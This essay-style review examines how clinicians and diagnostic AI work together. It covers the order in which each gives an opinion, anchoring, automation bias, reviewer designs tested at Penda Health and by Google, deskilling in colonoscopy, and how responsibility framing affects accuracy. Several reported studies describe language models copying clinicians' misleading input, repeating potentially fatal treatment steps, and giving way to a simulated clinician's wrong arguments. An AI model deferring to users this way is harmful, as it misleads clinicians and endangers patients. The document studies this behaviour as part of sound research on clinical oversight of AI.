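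Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the 2024 trial, because both trials used the same cases and scoring, and the AI alone scored about the same in each. If correct, this would strongly support using AI as a collaborator, but the new trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot, and it differed from the 2024 trial in other ways. A third of the 2024 doctors had never used generative AI before, compared with 8% in the new trial. The new procedure also made every doctor paste in the whole case, which removes much of the problem of poor prompting. Within the new trial, the AI-first group, for whom the synthesis was optional, did at least as well as the group that saw it automatically. The gain may come more from giving a good model the complete case than from any discussion between doctor and AI.

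### The AI anchors too

In the AI-second group, the AI received the case and the doctor's answers together, with instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues noticed from the transcripts that it often seemed not to do this, and checked a sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group.

The study compared the AI's list with the three diagnoses a doctor had proposed for the same case. The AI's list contained all three in 3% of comparisons (1 of 29) when it had not seen the doctor's answers, and in 48% (14 of 29) when it had. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The check covered only two of the six cases, and another language model did the matching, but neither limitation is likely to explain a difference this large.

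So the doctor and the AI can each anchor on the other's opinion. The AI's anchoring is harder for the doctor to notice than her own might be, because the AI presents the result as its own analysis. In the earlier table of 100 patients, more cases would now fall in the column of shared errors.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much harm can result when a model sees a clinician's opinion before answering. They tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some models were run at several settings for how long they reason, making 21 versions in all. Each version answered each case 20 times under three conditions: with the case alone, with an expert's diagnoses and next steps added, and with misleading diagnoses and next steps added. The misleading input left out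 the correct diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly take, some of them dangerous.

Expert input improved every version, raising the rate at which the correct diagnosis appeared on the AI's list by 20.4 percentage points on average. Part of this gain is copying, since the correct diagnosis was on the expert's list, and Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. Misleading input lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, with a significant drop in 14 of the 21 versions. The effect varied very widely. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lost 29.8 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

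The models also repeated the dangerous steps. Clinicians had graded each step by the harm it could do. Of the steps graded as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%. An AI meant to catch a doctor's mistake may instead repeat it and give reasons for it.

Arguing with the model does not reliably fix this. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible but incorrect one when the model was right. GPT-4o gave way 100% of the time when the clinician was right and 97% when the clinician was wrong, so its agreement was almost no evidence of who was right. GPT-5 with reasoning on gave way about 27% of the time when the clinician was right and 6% or 7% when the clinician was wrong. A doctor arguing with GPT-5 would often fail to correct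 its mistakes, but if it did give way, that would be some evidence that the doctor was right.

Some remedies are easy to apply. In three models that Lopez and colleagues tested further, adding a sentence in which the clinician admits to being unsure recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input. Running the model many times and keeping only the steps that recur in most runs cut the average repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%, but also discarded about a fifth of the helpful ones. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's list before entering any human reasoning.

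The doctor does not have to see that list first, since the software can store it until she has entered hers. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to ignore text it could read, which is much weaker protection than withholding the text. However, keeping the answers apart protects only the AI's first opinion, because the model can read everything the doctor has written once the discussion starts.

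The simulations included no doctors, so they can't show how often a clinician would act on a mistake the AI repeated from its input. The misleading input was also worse than most real input. But when Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o real answers from doctors in the Everett trial, the overlap rose just as steeply. The share of runs in which the AI's list included at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 8% to 79%.

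### Serial and concurrent help compared

In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that doctors who diagnosed first agreed with the AI more than doctors who saw its opinion at once. We would expect the reverse if seeing the AI's opinion at once makes doctors follow it, as with the dog X-rays.

Researchers built PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, and tested it on 82 real cases of rare hormonal disease. PULSE put the correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases. Junior specialists working alone did so in 35%, and residents (doctors still in training) in 23%. Five junior specialists then worked serially, giving their own answer before reviewing PULSE's. Three other junior specialists and three residents worked concurrently, with PULSE's answer beside the case from the start.

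Both arrangements brought most doctors close to PULSE's own level. The serial specialists got 48% to 56% right, the concurrent specialists 45% to 60%, and the concurrent residents 49% to 62%. The serial doctors' results tracked the AI's more closely, scoring 0.72 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect correspondence, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for the concurrent specialists. Huang and colleagues read this as a sign that concurrent doctors treated the AI as one more source of information and kept their own judgment.

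That may be so, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Different doctors worked in each arrangement, so a few individuals with strong habits could produce the whole pattern. Lower agreement also doesn't always mean independent judgment. Doctors in the concurrent arrangement were right where PULSE was wrong in 4% to 17% of cases, and wrong where it was right in 7% to 24%. Huang and colleagues also report that wrong suggestions misled doctors particularly when the suggestions appeared early, which is hard to reconcile with their own interpretation.

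The two studies' results may also differ because the tasks did. The radiologists were right about most findings before they saw the AI's answer, so they had little reason to reconsider. The junior specialists faced a disease that affects one person in 100,000. They were usually wrong at first and probably knew they were guessing, and they corrected 35% to 47% of their initial mistakes after seeing PULSE's answer. Giving an opinion first seems to protect a doctor's judgment only when she has some confidence in it. When she is guessing, she may defer to the AI whether it answers first or second, in which case a rule about order will do little to prevent it.

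### A reviewer in live care

All of these experiments used stored cases. Much larger tests of the reviewer design, with real patients, took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship and often have no senior colleague to ask.

Penda began with an AI that gave feedback when a clinician pressed a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that an internal audit of 100 cases found no harmful advice and mostly very good advice, but that clinicians used the button in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct feedback. A system that waits for a request also depends on clinicians suspecting that they need help, which they usually don't when they have overlooked something.

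The second version, AI Consult, runs automatically, but the clinician still makes every decision. Each time she finishes a part of the record, such as the history, the tests or the diagnosis, the record goes to GPT-4o, which returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that she may open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must read and acknowledge before continuing.

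Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about taking it back. Running the check earlier, as the clinician left each field, solved this, but in testing, acknowledging one alert could set off the next before the clinician had finished typing. Penda also adjusted the threshold for red alerts. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, stayed red because no examination is complete without them. Alerts about gaps in the patient's history were reasonable but so frequent that Penda relaxed the standard, because it feared clinicians would start ignoring all of them.

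Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 32% fewer history-taking errors, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. DiMe's review also reports the last two figures. The share of visits that drew a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35% over the study, so clinicians were avoiding some problems before any alert appeared. They may have become better at medicine, or only at writing notes that don't trigger alerts. The reviewers were also judging the notes, so they could not easily tell the difference. Every author worked for Penda, OpenAI or the county government.

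*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the same clinics. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed about 9,300 of their patients for 14 days. This appears to be the Kenyan trial that Ranji cited for its better records and unchanged outcomes. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. A modest benefit is possible, but the trial did not establish one.

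The weak point may be how clinicians responded to the alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them wholly or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% fully and 57% partly, and did not follow the remaining 23%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. A red alert can make clinicians stop and read, but they still decide whether to order the test. They may have lacked the time, or their patients may have lacked the money.

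The design can work very well. In a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri described hearing a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. She credited AI Consult, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Events like this are too rare to show up in a trial that counts treatment failures over two weeks.

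AI Consult also has a form of the anchoring problem that nobody has measured. It ran on GPT-4o, the model that misleading clinicians swayed most in the simulations by Lopez and colleagues, and it read the clinician's notes every time. The problem may be smaller because its job was to find faults in a plan rather than list diagnoses, and because its early checks ran before the clinician had entered a diagnosis. But it had access only to what she had typed, so it would have to detect when she had left out a question.

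### What each order protects

| Order | Clinician's independence | AI's independence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | Weak | Strong | About a minute less per case in one trial, possibly by chance |
| Clinician first, AI reads her answer | Strong at the start | Weak | About a minute more in the same trial |
| Clinician first, AI sees only the case | Strong at the start | Strong until discussion begins | No measurable cost with X-rays |
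| Both at once | Disputed | Strong if the AI sees only the case | No measurable saving with X-rays |
| AI as reviewer | Strong until an alert | Weak, since it reads her notes | Median visit of 11 minutes with or without it |

Speed is a poor reason for choosing any of these arrangements. The differences are small, and the only significant one in the Everett trial depended on excluding some participants. It matters more whose opinion stays independent of the other's. A hospital can keep both independent if the doctor answers first and the AI doesn't receive her answer until it has given its own. Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement requires this, but their other suggestion, software that only responds to a diagnosis the doctor has already made, gives up the AI's independence.

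A doctor's independent opinion is most useful when she and the AI are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. If the AI is much better at a task, she may score higher by reading its answer first, as the results for actionable decisions in the Everett trial suggest, and insisting on her own view would mainly preserve her errors. But reading the AI's answer first would also take away her means of noticing when it is wrong. In a busy clinic, few doctors would write out a full assessment for every sore throat, so having the AI review the doctor's decision is probably the most realistic way to keep her thinking first. The order may also matter after a mistake, which a mock-juror study examines by comparing radiologists who read a scan once or twice.

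## How clinicians check AI output, and when the check fails

In each of these orders, a clinician at some point has to decide whether an AI's output is right. The case for using AI as a supervised tool depends on how well she does this. If she catches most of the AI's mistakes, patients benefit from both the software's speed and the clinician's review. If she misses them, her signature still establishes who is responsible, but it does little to protect the patient.

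### The steps of a check

A check has four steps. The clinician receives the output and compares it with the evidence about the patient. She then accepts, edits or rejects it, and signs. The table shows what each step requires for the man with chest pain.

| Step | What she needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The output arrives | Time to consider it before she has to act | "Low risk" appears while a dozen people are waiting, and she only glances at it |
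| She compares it with the evidence | Access to the evidence and the skill to interpret it | She reads the same triage note as the AI, which does not mention pain at rest |
| She accepts, edits or rejects it | Authority to refuse | She may keep the man in, but she has to defend every such decision to a manager who is short of beds |
| She signs | Enough control to answer for the result | She signs for a decision that she had thirty seconds to consider |

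DiMe's review named time, information and authority as requirements of real supervision. Supervision also requires skill, because a doctor who could not have reached the diagnosis herself may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one. She also needs access to evidence beyond the patient's record. She can find a mistake in the AI's reasoning by rereading the note it used, but she has to talk to the patient to find a fact missing from the note.

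### How many errors get through

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the clinician catches and corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes. The share of cases that are still wrong after her review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Here *e*(1 − *d*) counts the AI errors she misses, and (1 − *e*)*w* counts the errors she adds. This formula is the earlier one for a doctor and an AI together, rearranged to count errors instead of correct answers.

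Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and the clinician corrects 60% of those errors and never changes a correct output. In 100 cases, the AI makes 10 errors, she corrects 6, and 4 remain. If she also wrongly changes 2% of the 90 correct outputs, she adds 1.8 errors, for a total of 5.8. If she wrongly changes 6.7% of them, she adds as many errors as she removes, so her review takes time without reducing the total.

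When *w* is zero, review can't leave more errors than the AI made. A doctor who approves everything therefore does no worse than the AI alone, but she may do worse than she would have without it. A weak check is most dangerous when the AI is less accurate than the doctor, or when a hospital adopted the AI only because it expected the check to catch errors.

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but a clinician's attention varies. In *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark* (2024), Julia Adler-Milstein, Donald Redelmeier and Robert Wachter argued that people are poor at staying alert for occasional mistakes by a system that is usually right, so hospitals should not rely on clinicians' vigilance as their main protection. Wachter nevertheless supports combining doctors with AI, and predicted that AI-aided doctors would give the best care.

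AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output. It warns of "vigilance decrement", in which people monitor a system less closely because it rarely fails. This may be one reason radiologists override AI less often over time, though they may also have learned that it is usually right. AHRQ adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Hospitals often introduce AI to relieve that pressure, but clinicians may save time only by checking less carefully.

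A more accurate model can leave patients better off even if clinicians' attention fades as errors become rarer. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, and the clinician then catches only 20% of errors instead of 60%. The errors that get through still fall, from 4 per 100 cases to 1.6. The risk is that the hospital assumes her checks are as reliable as before, and so uses the AI for cases in which a missed error would be much more serious.

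### Physicians shown wrong advice

The Everett trial left open how much wrong AI advice harms doctors' diagnoses. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

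Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (plausible range 8 to 20). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If these averages cover all six cases, as the design suggests, the loss on the three cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large.

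The conditions were fairly good for checking. The physicians had training, about 12 minutes per case and no obligation to read the advice. The written cases also included the relevant facts, so the physicians didn't have to notice that a question had gone unasked. But the researchers chose the errors, and mistakes that a model makes naturally may be easier or harder to spot.

The trial can't isolate a bias towards machines, because it didn't test whether the same wrong advice from a human doctor would have misled these physicians just as much. It also had no group working without advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of the good advice the other group received.

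The source of wrong advice matters less for safety. A hospital that relies on a clinician's check needs her to catch errors, and a missed heart attack is equally serious whether she deferred because the advice came from a computer or would have deferred to anyone. A systematic mistake in a widely used model can also affect every hospital that uses it, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the few doctors who ask him.

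### Too much trust and too little

How sceptical a doctor should be of an AI's answer depends partly on which of them is more accurate, as a study of skin disease illustrates. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. After judging whether each citation supported CORA's answer, they kept or changed their own.

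The clinicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues don't use the formula for surviving errors, but they report the counts needed to apply it.

| Among 736 decisions | Count | In the formula |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer was wrong | 92 | *e* = 12.5% |
| The AI was wrong, but the physician ended up right | 31 of 92 | *d* = 34% |
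| The AI was right, but the physician ended up wrong | 67 of 644 | *w* = 10% |
| The physician's final answer was wrong | 128 | 17.4% |

The physicians made 215 errors alone and 128 with the AI. The AI alone would have made 92. Of those 128 errors, 67 came from rejecting the AI's right answers and 61 from accepting its wrong ones or sharing its mistakes. Telling doctors who are less accurate than the AI to be more sceptical could easily lead to more errors. But these were exam questions, and the gap between doctors and AI may be smaller or reversed with real patients.

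The citations strongly influenced whether physicians accepted CORA's answers, including when those answers were wrong. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, she switched to its answer 77% of the time if she thought at least one citation supported it, and 34% of the time if she thought none did. When she was right and CORA was wrong, she kept her own answer in 23 of 25 cases where she thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where she thought at least one did.

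Checking the sources was sensible on average. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians found a supporting citation, and on 66% of the others. But when a wrong answer came with a convincing source, most of the physicians who had started out right accepted it. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already wavering may have read the citation more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, checking an AI against sources it selected has a weakness, because a doctor who looks up the guideline herself has a better chance of finding the sentence that contradicts the answer.

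Explanations of an AI's reasoning don't reliably help clinicians catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second opinions, summarises a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### Reviewing g-AMIE's work

The "g" in g-AMIE, Google's version of AMIE for physician review, stands for "guardrailed". Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how it works:

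1. g-AMIE takes the patient's history in a text chat. It may not give individual medical advice, which means any diagnosis or recommendation that is specific to that patient. A separate program screens each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that break the rule.
2. When the chat ends, g-AMIE writes a medical note with the patient's account, any findings, the possible diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient what the diagnosis is and what to do next.
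3. A physician opens the note and the draft in a web page that Google calls the clinician cockpit, with the full transcript beside them. She can edit everything except the transcript.
4. She either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation with the patient.

Vedadi and colleagues call this "asynchronous oversight" because the physician doesn't have to be present during the chat. In principle, it meets the conditions for a real check quite well. She can choose when to review, see what the patient wrote, and use an explicit option on the page to refuse.

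The researchers tested g-AMIE with actors in 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career primary care physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same task under the same restriction. Another 20 physicians, with more experience, reviewed the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had taken the history. They were told to act as if they would be responsible for the patient.

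| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice in the chat | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Put the correct diagnosis first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer approved the message, edited or not | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 17% | 20% |

g-AMIE did the intake well, but the review added little to its diagnoses. The reviewers' edits improved the diagnostic quality of its notes in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. They helped more often with the clinicians' notes, which had more errors to correct. The formula predicts this pattern, since a reviewer has fewer chances to help and more chances to do damage as the work she reviews gets better.

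A high approval rate is poor evidence that reviewers checked the AI's output well. The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message in 56 of 60 scenarios, but the independent physicians who graded the whole process rated the reviewer's decision favourably in only half. In most cases, they thought the reviewer had not edited the note appropriately.

Reviewers can correct more than the diagnosis. Many edits to both g-AMIE's and the clinicians' notes added an instruction to escalate, such as sending the patient for more urgent care. In one example from Vedadi and colleagues, g-AMIE's note did not mention that the patient might need to go into hospital. Such edits could matter more to a patient than the order in which diagnoses are listed.

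The reviewer also depends on the questions that g-AMIE asked. It covered 64% of the red flags that the scenario writers considered important, more than either group of clinicians (40% and 52%), but it missed more than a third. To notice from the transcript that nobody asked the man about pain at rest, the reviewer has to think of the question herself, with a finished and plausible diagnosis already on the screen.

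Reviewing g-AMIE's output took about 40% less of a physician's time than conducting a full consultation by text. The comparison is rough because the consultation times came from an earlier Google study, and it leaves out any follow-up visits. Google's own summary, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), reports that long notes slowed the reviewers down and that they found the work mentally demanding. It also cautions against reading the results as a contest between AI and clinicians. The clinicians had no training in this unusual workflow, and physicians in particular are not used to withholding advice.

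### A live supervisor in a Boston clinic

Google's study with real patients used a stricter check. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. This version of AMIE could suggest possible diagnoses to the patient, worded tentatively and with a disclaimer. A physician, whom the study calls the AI supervisor, watched each chat live through screen-sharing. She had to stop it if she saw any of the following:

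- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- serious distress caused by the conversation
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop.

Afterwards, she spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes she had noticed. A different clinician saw the patient up to five days later and could read AMIE's transcript and summary beforehand.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, which is statistically compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. They stepped in with a remark three times. One supervisor asked further questions to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's description of a past operation as still to come. The reviewers of g-AMIE also often added something about emergencies.

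The stop rule measured danger during the conversation, so it provides little evidence about diagnostic accuracy. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis matched the final one in 56% of cases, and its list of up to seven contained the final diagnosis in 90%. Supervisors had no reason to stop a chat merely because the first choice might later turn out to be wrong. They were also watching relatively safe conversations, because the clinic had screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems.

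The later check, by the clinician who saw the patient, was less reliable. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, these clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. Study staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it, which took time. Some clinicians also disliked reviewing the same patient twice, once when the transcript arrived and again when they prepared for the clinic. These problems were logistical, and a hospital could largely fix them by adding the transcript to the patient's record automatically.

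In 75% of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had read the material, the clinician called it helpful, and in 57% the clinician said it had probably or definitely changed what they did in the visit. In interviews, clinicians described a shift from gathering information to verifying it. This saves effort, but it is also the change from decision-maker to reviewer that AHRQ describes. Some of the supervisors warned about overreliance and about anchoring, which was not a risk for clinicians who missed the email and heard the patient's story first.

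Live supervision takes a physician's attention for the whole conversation, so it can't save much of her time, but it makes sense as a precaution in early research. Brodeur and colleagues describe an arrangement that falls between the two Google designs. A physician has to rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot run by the company Alan Health, within 15 minutes.

Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the study had no control group, so it can't show whether patients did better than they would have with ordinary care. Google's nationwide randomised study with the US healthcare provider Included Health is meant to make that comparison. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

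### Whether supervisors keep their skills

To catch an AI's mistakes, a doctor needs to be able to do the work without it. If she loses that ability by relying on the AI, which researchers call deskilling, she will catch a smaller share of its errors even when she has plenty of time and is paying attention.

The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. AI software marks possible polyps on the screen as she works. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. The software can raise this rate while it is on. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, review a trial at 12 English hospitals in which the rate was 56.6% with AI and 48.4% without it.

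*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopies done without AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared those done in the three months before four centres introduced AI with those done in the three months after. Across 1,443 procedures, the 19 experienced doctors' unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

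This is a large drop for three months, but the study was not randomised. According to the review, the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. The centres also still used AI for other patients in the later period. If doctors kept the difficult cases for the software, or took less care when it was off, their detection rate would fall without any loss of skill.

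A Norwegian trial has since found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

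| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using the software, but in an analysis that allowed for differences between individual doctors, almost none of that gain remained afterwards. This suggests they learned little from the AI.

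The Polish doctors still had AI for some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so the two studies addressed different questions. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would not help a hospital that intends to keep its AI, because its doctors would permanently be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

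The Norwegian result also offers only limited reassurance about experienced doctors. AI didn't help them while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The figures are also consistent with a fall of up to 24% in their odds of finding a polyp, which is smaller than the 31% that Budzyń and colleagues estimated but would matter to patients. Among all 13 doctors, six found fewer polyps after AI than before, five found more and two stayed about the same.

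Pedersen and colleagues also discuss work by Okumura and colleagues, who found that doctors maintained their unassisted detection rates over three years of AI use. But doctors would normally improve with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

Deskilling is a plausible risk, supported by one worrying result, but later results mostly point the other way. These studies measured how well doctors find polyps without the software, not how well they catch polyps the software has missed, which is the skill supervisors need. It would also be a mistake to apply the percentages to doctors who check a language model's diagnoses.

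### Directing attention to the right cases

Clinicians can't check every output closely, so it would help them to know which ones to focus on. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way of telling them. As in their first trial, physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases with a language model's recommendations available, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. This time, 72 physicians took part and the model was ChatGPT-5.1.

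Half of the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a green, amber or red rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. Physicians who had these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

The result is promising because the cues take little of the doctor's time. The physicians received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The lights also depend on the three models making different mistakes from the one they rate. If all four share an error, the light may be green for a wrong answer, giving the doctor another reason to accept it, as the convincing citation did for physicians who saw it. Errors that researchers insert may be easier for other models to detect than errors that models tend to share.

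A hospital would also need to know whether its own checks work, and it can't learn this from how often clinicians accept AI output. An acceptance rate of 93% could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is reading its output. The hospital could estimate how many errors clinicians catch by giving them practice cases with known mistakes. It could estimate how often they replace correct output with a mistake by asking independent doctors to review a sample of overrides against what later happened to the patients. With both figures and the AI's error rate, it could work out whether the check removes more errors than it adds, and for which kinds of case.

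A hospital could match the amount of checking to the risk. Where the AI is clearly more accurate than the clinician and mistakes are minor, a light check may be enough. Where the AI is weaker, or a missed error could kill someone, the clinician needs enough time to examine the patient and form her own view. The name the hospital gives the system may also influence how closely she checks its output.

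## Whether calling AI a colleague weakens oversight

A hospital could call the same triage program "Chest Pain Decision Support" or "Alma, your triage colleague". Critics of names like Alma worry that doctors will check a "low risk" result less carefully if they think a colleague has already assessed the patient. The best-known evidence for this comes from an experiment on office managers, which found the effect only among those whose employers already listed AI systems on the organisation chart.

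### Three changes that can arrive together

Renaming a tool is only one part of turning it into a collaborator. When the hospital introduces Alma, it might also tell doctors that the software's developer shares responsibility for mistakes, or redesign the screen so that doctors record their own assessments before seeing Alma's.

The AI's label, the stated split of responsibility and the workflow could each affect how a clinician checks the AI's work. The label may change whose work she thinks she is reviewing and how competent she expects its author to be. The split of responsibility may change what she expects to happen to her if a mistake gets through. The workflow determines what she already knows when the AI's answer appears, and it can make her stop when she and the AI disagree.

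### Telling doctors who is responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, varied the stated split of responsibility while keeping the AI's name and the order of work the same. They recruited 105 licensed hospital physicians through a Chinese online research platform and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each of four groups.

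The physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. Each case went like this:

1. The physician gave a diagnosis and rated her confidence in it from 1 to 7.
2. She saw a diagnosis from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its reasons.
3. If the two diagnoses matched, she went on to the next case. If they differed, she could revise hers and rate her confidence again.

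Before starting, three of the groups read a statement about how responsibility was divided between clinicians and the AI's developers. One statement made the clinician fully responsible, and another split responsibility equally. The third group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", also saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group saw no statement or reminders.

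| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Clinician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Physicians in the equal-responsibility group were about 10 percentage points less accurate than the control group, though the difference could be due to chance (P = .07; plausible range from 20 points lower to 1 point higher). Their confidence also matched their accuracy significantly less well than the control group's did. Yet they reported a lower mental load and a better sense of collaboration.

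The group that received reminders was the most accurate of the four, but its physicians reported the same benefits as those in the least accurate group. A hospital that asked its doctors how well they worked with the AI might therefore not learn which arrangement was more accurate.

Telling clinicians that they were fully responsible did not measurably help. The control group had probably assumed they were responsible, as clinicians normally are, so the others may have learned nothing new from the statement. The groups were also too small to rule out an effect of nine points in either direction.

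The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 points, with a plausible range from 4 to 21. The difference remains statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing four groups. However, each group had only 24 physicians, and they knew which arrangement they were in. The equal group sizes are also slightly odd, because simple randomisation followed by exclusions would leave 24 people in all four groups only about one time in 900. The platform may have filled each group to a quota, but the paper does not describe this.

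Liu and Wu suggest responsibility diffusion as the reason physicians with equal responsibility were less accurate, but they acknowledge that they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. Their other results cast doubt on a simple version of that explanation. Physicians in the equal-responsibility group agreed with the AI and changed their answers more often than the control group did. So did those who received reminders, and these two groups did not differ significantly on either measure. If the equal-responsibility group had merely relied on the AI more, its accuracy should have moved towards the AI's, and a recent model would normally do well on licensing questions. The group may have changed its answers in the wrong cases, or it may have included weaker physicians by chance. The four groups' initial accuracy did not differ significantly, but with so few people a difference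 of several points could go undetected.

The calibration figures also need careful interpretation. Liu and Wu define calibration as the absolute difference between confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and accuracy, scored 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. Calculated case by case, this difference could not plausibly average 0.040. A physician who got seven of ten cases right would have to be almost certain of those seven diagnoses and have almost no confidence in the other three, even though she had just submitted them. Liu and Wu probably compared each physician's average confidence with her share of correct diagnoses.

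On that measure, a physician who is 70% confident in every case and gets seven out of ten right has a perfect score. But she is just as confident in the three cases she gets wrong, so her confidence doesn't help a supervisor decide which cases to recheck.

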